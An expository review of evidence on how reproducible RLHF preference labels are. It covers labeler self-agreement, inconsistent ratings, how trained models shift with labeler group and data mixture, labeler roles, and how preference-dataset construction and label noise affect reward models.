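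*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, measured how often people agree with themselves. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 pairs (68 percent). If random errors caused all the changes, each judgment had about a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

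With 75 judgments, the 95 percent interval is about 57 to 79 percent, and it should be wider because only ten people made the judgments. Participants could also call a pair a tie, so some of the 24 changes may be moves from a slight preference to a tie rather than reversals. However, a language model had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, which should have made the choice easier. Even the top of the interval is far below the 100 percent that completely fixed preferences would produce.

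Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases when they had called it much better, and in 17 of 29 when they had called it slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives this as a reason to test its reward model only on strong preferences. The pattern is plausible, but the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be chance. The study also cannot measure how far labelers agree with each other, because each participant judged answers to personal questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

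Dsouza and Kovatchev come closer to measuring self-agreement, because the same students compared and rated the same items at different times. A student's preferences matched across the two formats 60 percent of the time, only slightly more often than two different students matched when using the same format (59 percent for comparisons and 54 percent for ratings). The gap is somewhat clearer in weighted kappa, which was 0.50 for students with themselves and, between different students, 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings. Switching formats may have changed some answers, so an exact repeat would probably have shown higher self-agreement and a larger gap.

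The items that caused disagreement also changed with the format. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. Students disagreed strongly, by 3 points or more, on roughly a tenth of the items in each format, and the overlap between the two sets was 25 percent. Since the same two students judged each item both times, stable differences in what they wanted should have produced disagreement on the same items.

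However, this comparison understates the overlap. In the rating format, Dsouza and Kovatchev measured disagreement about a response's score, not about which response was better. A strict student and a generous one can give the same response a 1 and a 4 and still prefer the same response in the pair. Each item also had only two judgments per format, so the measure of disagreement was noisy, and noise lowers any correlation.

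Dsouza and Kovatchev then pooled the labels from both formats, which gave four per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.44 to 0.45, and they concluded that merging did not resolve the ambiguous cases. But alpha measures the reliability of a single judgment, so adding equally reliable labelers does not change it. The majority vote can still become much more accurate, as it would if random errors caused the disagreement. Comparing the majority votes of two new panels would have been a better test.

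They also found that removing the items with the strongest disagreements raised kappa above 0.7, and took this as a sign of good data. But removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, and a new pair of students might have disagreed about different items.

### Four kinds of answer

Repeat judgments show that people change their answers, but not why. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should find out whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of answer.

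- Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. The term comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Different wording can bring other considerations to mind and change the answer.
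- Measurement artifacts come from faults in the procedure, such as a labeler misunderstanding the task.
- Genuine preferences remain much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, repairing faulty tasks, and training on genuine preferences. They also warn of a problem that repeat judgments cannot detect. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so their different readings of the question look like a difference in values. Labelers left to define "helpful" for themselves, as in Bai and colleagues' project, could easily differ in this way.

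Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people rate inconsistently in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. The team looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 candidates, or 20 percent. But the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71 the replies differed, so rating them differently was not inconsistent.

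When the team also required both replies to come from the same model, 44 cases remained. One person rated the same friendly response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. The team classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

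These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how often people rate a greeting the same way twice. The classification also relied on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. An inconsistent rating caused by a misclick would also look the same as a non-attitude.

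In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request.

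The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Labelers rated the first 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they thought the first was worse, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. A pair of questions about security research is better evidence of unstable judgments. The two versions averaged 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of labelers rated them more than 30 points apart.

### Does filtering remove noise or change the population?

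The most striking claim in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is that removing inconsistent labelers from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The filter behind this claim did not use the pairs of similar prompts. Three language models first sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each labeler and theme with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated

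inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means a labeler's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read that as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a low ratio as a sign of stable ones. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A labeler who separates mild questions about privacy from dangerous ones will have high variance within the theme, while one who rates every such prompt 90 will have none. The ratio therefore measures how uniformly a labeler rates prompts on a theme, not whether she would repeat her ratings.

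The researchers split the labelers at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the full group, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Using the more consistent half instead of the full group changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6 percent refers to the 17 prompts alone, the dataset would have about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, the dataset would have about 150, and filtering out inconsistent labelers would have changed the verdict on only 11 percent of them.

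Some flips would occur with any filter, because a prompt with an average close to 50 can change sides when the group changes. Removing a random half of the labelers many times would show how many flips to expect from changing the group alone. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the two halves only with the full group, so their count doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency.

The average ratings suggest that the filter selects people who apply a stricter standard, as well as changing any noise. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and across labelers the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the 14 prompts in the paper's wording analysis are typical, random answers could explain at most about 5 of those 13 points, because those prompts average about 55 overall and a labeler who picks numbers at random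 averages 50.

Ghafouri and colleagues instead conclude from the same gap that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so treating all labelers equally makes the majority too lenient. This is consistent with their data, but testing whether the stricter labelers are also more reliable would require exact repeats. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a project of 10,000 judgments would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

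Dropping inconsistent labelers may also be the wrong remedy. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between labelers account for only about 11 percent of the variance that the model does not attribute to personal characteristics, while differences between themes account for about half. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Inconsistency therefore depends more on the theme than on the labeler, and removing a labeler also removes her answers on themes where she was consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

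### Whether weak preferences are still usable

Inconsistent labels can still be informative. If someone chooses response A in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model is designed to estimate such probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, as long as the variation reflects considerations that matter to the labeler. They reject it for non-attitudes, where the labeler has no real preference, and for variation caused by wording or the order of the responses.

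Random answers weaken a measured preference but don't reverse it. Suppose 90 percent of people with an opinion prefer response A, but 30 percent of all labels are guesses. Response A then wins 78 percent of comparisons, and the difference in reward scores that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Response A still ranks higher, but the reward model is less confident and researchers need more labels for it to learn the ranking.

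More labels cannot correct for wording or order effects that push most people in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether a richer statistical model, with separate terms for each labeler and item, could absorb these effects. They agree that such models exist but argue that a label without information about values needs different treatment from one whose meaning depends on the wording. Estimating a wording effect also requires data with more than one wording. A replication with new labelers but the same questions and screen layout will reproduce both the effect and the result, while a team that uses different questions may not, even if its labelers are equally careful.

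## How the trained model changes when different people label the data

Agreement statistics describe only the labels. Training combines thousands of labels into one model, and this may cancel out the differences between labelers or amplify them. To find out which happens, researchers have to retrain on other people's labels and keep everything else unchanged.

### InstructGPT and labelers it had not learned from

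Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had labeled its training data. In one, they hired new labelers through the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, to judge the finished models, but did not give them the screening test. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. They also agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the training labelers, so the result did not depend on screening for like-minded people.

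In the other test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with three seeds. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of the choices made by held-out groups and 72.4 ± 0.4 percent of those made by labelers whose data they were trained on. The figure for held-out groups is only 3 points below the rate at which training labelers agree with each other.

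Both tests support the claim that InstructGPT improves on GPT-3 for people recruited in much the same way. The improvement is large because GPT-3 often fails to attempt the task. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, none about a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 fails, but almost any labeler would prefer InstructGPT's response to it.

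An average win rate over many prompts changes little when labelers disagree on only a few of them. Suppose labelers prefer InstructGPT 85 percent of the time on every kind of prompt, and a new pool reverses that preference on the 5 percent of prompts that concern politics or religion. The overall win rate falls to 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 15, or 81.5 percent. That 3.5-point drop is barely larger than the 3-point margin of error that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their own 85 percent, so a complete reversal on contested prompts could easily go unnoticed.

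The cross-validation has a similar limitation. All five groups had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers, worked from the same instructions, and could ask questions in the same chat room. Most comparisons also had only one labeler, so a held-out group had mostly judged different responses than the other four had. The 2.8-point drop therefore combines the effects of new labelers and new responses.

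Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out test as preliminary and call for studies of broader groups and of inputs where people disagree. Their labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also say that the average preference may be the wrong target on some subjects. For example, developers may want to give a minority group's labels more weight for text that mainly affects that group.

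### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on labels from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants labeled 1,761 pairs of a prompt and a response, all related to gender. The prompts came from existing test sets, and a model without safety training wrote the responses. For some responses, the researchers instructed the model to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

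Each person rated five items on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. An average of 3.1 labelers rated each item, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

Some of the disagreement was between groups of labelers. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than those of comparable women, so if half of women called a response toxic, about 45 percent of men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 percent higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44 percent higher for Black labelers than for White ones. Living in Germany rather than the United States had no significant effect on ratings of any of the five qualities.

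People within each group disagreed much more than these averages suggest. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black labelers. A labeler's group is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a particular response.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, none of which refused offensive requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

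| Labels compared | Quality scored | Difference, averaged over seven base models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's labels | 0.002 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' labels | 0.010 |
| White and Black labelers | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White labelers' labels | 0.001 |

GPT-4o-mini classified about 5 more responses out of every 100 as emotionally aware when the training labels came from liberals instead of conservatives. The team chose these three comparisons because the survey had already shown differences there, so the differences here are probably larger than is typical between groups. In each comparison, training on labels for one quality produced no significant difference between groups in the other quality.

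Conservative and Black labelers rated the responses as more emotionally aware, but models trained on their labels scored lower on emotional awareness. DPO uses only which of two responses is better, so raising all of a group's ratings by the same amount would not change the training preferences. The models could differ because the groups ranked the responses differently, but the survey averages do not establish that.

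### Were the group differences chance?

Seven base models may look like seven replications, but they all learned from the same labels. If the Black labelers in the sample happened to include a few people with unusual standards, every model trained on that group's ratings would inherit the effect. For base model m, the measured difference between two groups is

d_m = δ + s + e_m

Here δ is the true difference between the groups, s is the chance effect of which people and items ended up in each dataset, and e_m is noise specific to one base model. If the e_m are independent with equal variance, averaging over seven base models gives a variance of

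Var(s) + Var(e) / 7

Adding more base models reduces only the second term. Ali and colleagues pooled their results with a standard method from medical research that accounts for noise within each model and differences between models. This method cannot detect s, because s shifts all seven results together. The p-value for gender implies a standard error of about 0.011. If s had a standard deviation of 0.02, the full standard error would be about 0.023, and the difference of 0.035 would no longer be significant (p = 0.13).

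A random-halves control would measure how much trained models differ by chance. The researchers would split one labeler pool in two at random, train a model on each half and record the difference between the models, then repeat this with many new splits. The spread of these differences shows how large a gap between real groups must be to distinguish it from chance. For a small group, the random sets should be equally small. Ali and colleagues report no such control and no repeat training runs with different seeds.

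Their results on general knowledge give some idea of how noisy individual models are. They tested every model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark unrelated to toxicity or emotional awareness. The versions trained on liberals' labels did better than those trained on conservatives' labels for four base models and worse for three. The largest gaps were 2.8 percentage points in favour of the liberal version and 2.7 in favour of the conservative one, and the average difference was close to zero. Pooling seven base models seems to deal well with this noise, so the choice of people and items is the more serious gap in the evidence.

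Each person rated only five items, so different groups of labelers also rated largely different items. The 138 Black labelers supplied at most 690 ratings for each quality, from a pool of 1,761 items. In an equally large random sample of White labelers' ratings, only about a third of the items would be ones the Black labelers had also rated. Unless the team matched the items, a difference between the two models could come from the responses each group happened to see.

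Having each person rate only five items also causes a problem when the ratings are turned into preference pairs, with the higher-rated response counted as preferred. One labeler would rarely have rated two responses to the same prompt, so most pairs would combine ratings from different people. If a lenient labeler gives response A a 4 and a strict labeler gives response B a 3, A counts as preferred even if both labelers would have chosen B. Asking each person to compare two responses directly would avoid this problem.

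The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85 percent of them on average, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent interval is roughly 75 to 95 percent. GPT-4o-mini also applies a single standard to every model, and that standard may be closer to one group's than another's. The scores therefore cannot show whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' labels. Testing that would require new labelers from both groups to judge both models.

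### Choices that moved the result further

Ali and colleagues found that their own choices about how to process the ratings had larger effects. They tried five ways of handling disagreement and three rating scales, always with the toxicity ratings and DPO. The table shows how much each version lowered the toxicity score compared with the base models.

| Labels used for training | Approximate number | Toxicity reduction |
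|---|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating of each item | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 5,475 | 0.225 |
| All ratings except neutral ones, two-point scale | under 5,475 | 0.198 |
| Majority vote on each item | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One labeler's rating of each item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only items with unanimous ratings | 260 | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53 percent more than a majority vote did. But keeping every rating also provides three times as many labels as a majority vote. Training only on unanimous items leaves about 260, one twentieth of the full number, so its poor result may simply reflect a lack of data.

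The comparison between averages and majority votes is fairer, because both give one label for each of the same 1,761 items. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, twice the difference between women's and men's labels. Frequent ties may be the reason. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, such as 1, 3 and 5. The average is 3, but a majority vote with ties broken at random picks one of the three ratings. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single labeler's rating.

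Differences between the rating scales are harder to interpret. The team created the shorter scales by merging or dropping answers from the five-point scale, rather than asking people to rate on them. Coarser scales also produce more ties, which leave DPO with no preferred response. The five-point scale's advantage over one of the shorter scales is 2.6 times its advantage over the other, but the reported p-values are almost identical (0.0141 and 0.0140), so one may be a misprint.

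They also trained on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, comparing DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled responses to a prompt against each other. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. If a team repeated this study with new labelers but also changed the algorithm or how it combined ratings, it could easily mistake the effect of those changes for a difference between labelers.

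### Mixing the answers of two groups

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of mismatched items by changing only the answers. Using Pew Research Center opinion surveys of Americans, they compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They took each group's most common answer and kept only the questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

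The researchers used half of these questions for training, each in 25 reworded versions, which gave 2,500 examples for party. They built eleven training sets from the same questions. The share of examples with the Democratic answer rose from 0 to 100 percent across the sets in steps of 10, and the rest had the Republican answer.

They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer with an option number. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. In the DPO stage, each preference pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture determined how often the Democratic answer was marked as preferred. In the GRPO stage, the mixture set the probability that the reward favoured the Democratic answer each time a question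 came up. The final stage used the chosen mixture, and earlier stages used equal shares.

Liu and colleagues measured the results with an agreement score:

agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Let n₁ be the number of questions on which the model gives group 1's most common answer, and let n₂ be the same count for group 2. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often. If 60 percent of the training examples have group 1's answer, a score above 0.6 means that training has amplified the majority view.

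On questions covered in training, all three base models amplified the majority view on average. Their scores were 5.5 to 14.2 points further towards the majority than the training data, depending on the base model and the pair of groups. On questions left out of training, scores still moved in the direction of the mixture, but less strongly. The overall pattern remained when the team used the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most probable one, which can exaggerate the majority by turning a 60 to 40 split into a single answer. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

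### The effect of composition compared with the effect of the seed

Liu and colleagues trained every path on the party questions with three seeds, which gave them the seed comparison that Ali and colleagues lacked. The standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across the base models and paths. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this deviation for one mixture, but each figure combines all eleven mixtures.

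This can be compared with the effect of changing the labels for Llama-3.1-8B, because four of its paths have published scores for both 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers.

| Training path | Score at 40% | Score at 60% | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
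| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.056 |

Raising the Democratic share by 20 points raised the score by about 0.5. The difference between two runs with different seeds has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or 0.03 to 0.08 for these paths, so composition matters more than the seed here. Near an even split, changing the composition by one point moves the score by about 0.025, so the typical deviation of a single run due to the seed is about as large as the effect of a 1 to 2 point change in the mixture. Two studies whose data differed by 10 points could get visibly different results even if both trained their models without error.

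However, these labels differed from ordinary preference labels because nobody compared two model outputs. The researchers made the pairs from people's answers, using only each group's most common answer, which removed all disagreement within the groups. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans answered in similar proportions, but their most common answers were slightly different.

Real pools would therefore be less opposed than these mixtures. If 60 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans chose the same answer to a two-option question, replacing a pool of Democrats entirely with a pool of Republicans would shift the mixture by 15 points, not 100. The score for a set of such questions would still move by nearly 0.4 at the rate in the table. The small group differences in Ali and colleagues' experiment are compatible with this, because their groups overlapped heavily and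 they did not select items on which the groups took opposite sides.

The models also learned to pick certain option numbers. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options at test time, the effect of the mixture reversed direction in most cases. Many survey questions list their options in order of strength, so a group's answers can cluster at one end of the list. Among the religion questions used in training, for example, the evangelical answer had the higher number 67 percent of the time. A model can match that group's answers fairly often by favouring high numbers. The same habit might explain some of the shift on questions outside the training data, so an agreement score overstates how much a model has learned about the opinions themselves.

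### Labels from earlier training

Developers often continue training a model that has already learned from someone's preferences. To test what new labels can change in such a model, Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture of answers from the two parties. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring all eleven to equal agreement with both parties, using mixtures with 40 to 60 percent of answers from each. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started. To balance a strongly partisan version, DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could balance certain versions.

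If a replication further trains an already trained model on new labels, it may find little change because the old labels still largely determine the model's behavior. The researchers would then underestimate how much the choice of labelers matters. To compare two labeler pools, they need to start from the same model for both, preferably one that has not yet learned either pool's preferences.

The effect of old labels can also carry over to a new model through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite leanings answer mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense questions, then trained smaller student models on those answers. Each student leaned slightly towards the group its teacher preferred. On the opinion questions used to train the teachers, students of opposite teachers differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with about 63 points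 between the teachers.

### When a model should depend on its labelers

Whether a change in the model counts as a failed replication depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles.

- Extension: labelers apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. If a labeler departs from what the designers would have said, they can simply overrule the label.
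- Evidence: labelers provide independent information. It can concern a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.
- Authority: labelers have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the population. Their decision counts even if there is no correct answer for them to discover.

Coyne argues that a lone labeler has no such authority, but that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound by the group's decisions. One objection is that labelers answer to the designers who set up the process, so labelers cannot also have authority over those designers. Coyne replies that an organization can create a body with power over the organization's own decisions, as governments do with independent agencies.

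The distinction suggests different standards for a replication.

| Role of the labelers | Random halves of one pool produce different models | Pools from different populations produce different models |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Failure | Failure, since both should apply the designers' standard |
| Evidence about facts | Failure | At least one pool is unreliable |
| Evidence about a community's views | Failure, perhaps because the sample is too small | Expected if the communities differ |
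| Authority | Weakens the claim to represent the population | Expected if the populations want different things |

A difference between random halves of the labelers is a problem whatever role the labelers play. Even if each half has legitimate authority, a decision that depends on who happened to be drawn is a poor guide to what the population wants. When the labelers come from different populations, a difference is a defect only if they are all supposed to apply the same standard.

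Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's labelers partly for agreement with the researchers and settled difficult cases themselves, which treats labelers as an extension of the researchers' judgment. They also looked for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, as if the labelers were meant to report on a wider community. Held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT, which is good evidence that its advantage does not depend on a few particular workers. This result is weak evidence about a wider community's preferences, though, because people hired through the same two companies are not a representative sample of that community.

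Ali and colleagues wanted models to reflect diverse perspectives, so their labelers serve as evidence about communities, or perhaps as authorities. But the researchers ranked methods of handling disagreement by how much each lowered the toxicity score that GPT-4o-mini gave the trained model, which assumes that less toxicity by a single standard is always better. If the aim is to represent a community, the best method is the one whose model most closely matches that community's judgments, and a group that tolerates blunt language might prefer a model with a higher toxicity score.

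The labelers' role also affects how researchers should check and combine labels. High agreement is a sensible goal if labelers extend the designers' judgment or report facts. Coyne considers it an inappropriate goal when they represent a population, because their disagreement may be what researchers need to record. An alpha of 0.33 among conservatives would then be no reason to discard their labels. A single yes-or-no label is often adequate when labelers extend the designers' judgment, but the share of people who said yes better records a community's views. For labelers with authority, majority rule is a common starting point, although philosophers dispute it.

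Instructions can change a labeler's role without anyone noticing. Coyne contrasts questions such as which response best fits company policy, whether most people would find a response offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it at all. A labeler could answer these differently without being inconsistent, so a replication that changes the question may also change the labeler's task.

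Coyne recommends asking labelers to judge separate qualities instead of giving one overall preference, and deciding what role labelers should play for each quality. Developers could ask experts whether a medical answer is correct and ask a representative sample of people whether its tone is insulting. The original result would be in doubt if labels from a new panel of experts changed the model's medical answers, but not if labels from a sample in another country changed its tone, as long as the change in tone was larger than the change produced by splitting either sample randomly in half.

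## How results change from one preference dataset to another

Liu and colleagues could isolate the effect of people's answers because they kept the questions fixed. A team that switches from one public preference dataset to another simultaneously changes the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the labelers or AI judges, their instructions, and the rule that turns ratings into preference pairs. If the trained model then behaves differently, any of these changes could be the reason.

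Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public DPO datasets that differ in nearly all of these respects.

| Dataset | Size | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | More than seven earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Several earlier datasets, with a minimum score for preferred responses |
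| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores for responses from 17 language models |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Ratings by more than 1,000 people |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | Working code, preferred to a copy with deliberate bugs |

The datasets also overlap. TuluDPO shares many prompts with UltraFeedback, so a finding that holds on both has not passed two independent tests.

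### From ratings to preference pairs

Many datasets start as ratings of single responses, so someone has to choose which responses to pair. Suppose four models explain why the sky is blue, and a judge rates each answer out of 10.

| Response | Rating | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 9 | 120 words |
| B: correct but rambling | 7 | 300 words |
| C: partly wrong | 5 | 200 words |
| D: off topic | 2 | 30 words |

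A "best against worst" rule produces only one pair, A over D. A "best against random" rule pairs A with B, C or D with equal probability, which reduces the average rating gap from 7 points to 4.3. The model then has to learn finer distinctions than whether a response stays on topic.

The two rules can also produce pairs that favour opposite lengths. The preferred response, A, is longer than D but shorter than B and C. If many prompts follow this pattern, two teams could start from identical ratings and train one model that favours long answers and another that favours short ones. The random rule also depends on a seed, so two teams using it with different seeds will pick the same pair for only a third of prompts like this one.

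Asking people to compare responses directly avoids converting ratings into preferences, but the results differ from ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published direct comparisons for the prompts and responses in HelpSteer2. Three to five labelers first rated both responses in a pair on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But labelers showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A dataset built from the ratings would have to drop those pairs or break the ties arbitrarily.

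Some of these preferences may be guesses. Labelers could not declare a tie between two valid responses, and Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar judgments for each pair. If labelers saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for one side at random, three labelers would all choose the same side 25 percent of the time. But any group of five would contain at least three who agreed, so this procedure would always produce a consistent preference. The 45.5 percent therefore overstates how often ratings hide a real preference, though the published figures don't show by how much.

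The team also discarded the 10 percent of pairs on which even the three most similar judgments were far apart, and the 22 percent with an average preference of zero. Another team could reasonably keep some of these pairs and so train on a different dataset made from the same labels.

### Size, noise and similarity as predictors

Researchers could anticipate the effect of switching preference datasets if some simple property of a dataset predicted how good its reward model would be. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested three such properties: the number of pairs, the tolerance for wrong labels, and how much the two responses in a pair differ. They trained reward models from four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each of UltraFeedback, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), user votes from the chatbot comparison site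 LMSYS Arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

One study tested reward models trained on different preference datasets. It scored each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. More training data improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but at very different rates. The model trained on HH-RLHF reached 95 percent of its final accuracy with only 10 to 25 percent of the dataset's pairs, while the one trained on SafeRLHF required at least half.

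The choice of dataset affected RewardBench scores more than the amount of data did. Adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores, and in one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback gave the best results on ordinary chat at every sample size, while HH-RLHF did best on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. No dataset was best overall, so a finding that one dataset beats another may reverse if a repeat study uses different test questions.

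Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30 percent of training pairs to measure tolerance for noise. The table shows how much of its best held-out accuracy each reward model kept.

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
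| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are fairly robust, but a model can keep a high share of its best accuracy while doing little better than guessing. A model that guesses is right half the time, so it would keep 71 percent of a best accuracy of 70 percent. If Llama2-7B reached 70 percent on HH-RLHF with clean labels, keeping 78.9 percent of that would leave it at 55 percent, which is 5 points above guessing instead of 20. HH-RLHF was the least robust dataset for three of the base models. The exception was Llama2-7B-chat, whose developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

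Accuracy also does not measure a reward model's confidence. Randomly flipped labels, like random guesses, narrow the gap between reward scores without reversing it. If 90 percent of labels favour response A and researchers flip 30 percent of all labels at random, A's share falls to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 66 percent, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. The size of the gap affects the policy trained on these rewards. At β = 0.5, if the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the best policy writes A about 81 times as often as the alternative under clean labels and about 4 times as often under noisy ones. Two datasets can therefore produce reward models with equal accuracy but noticeably different policies.

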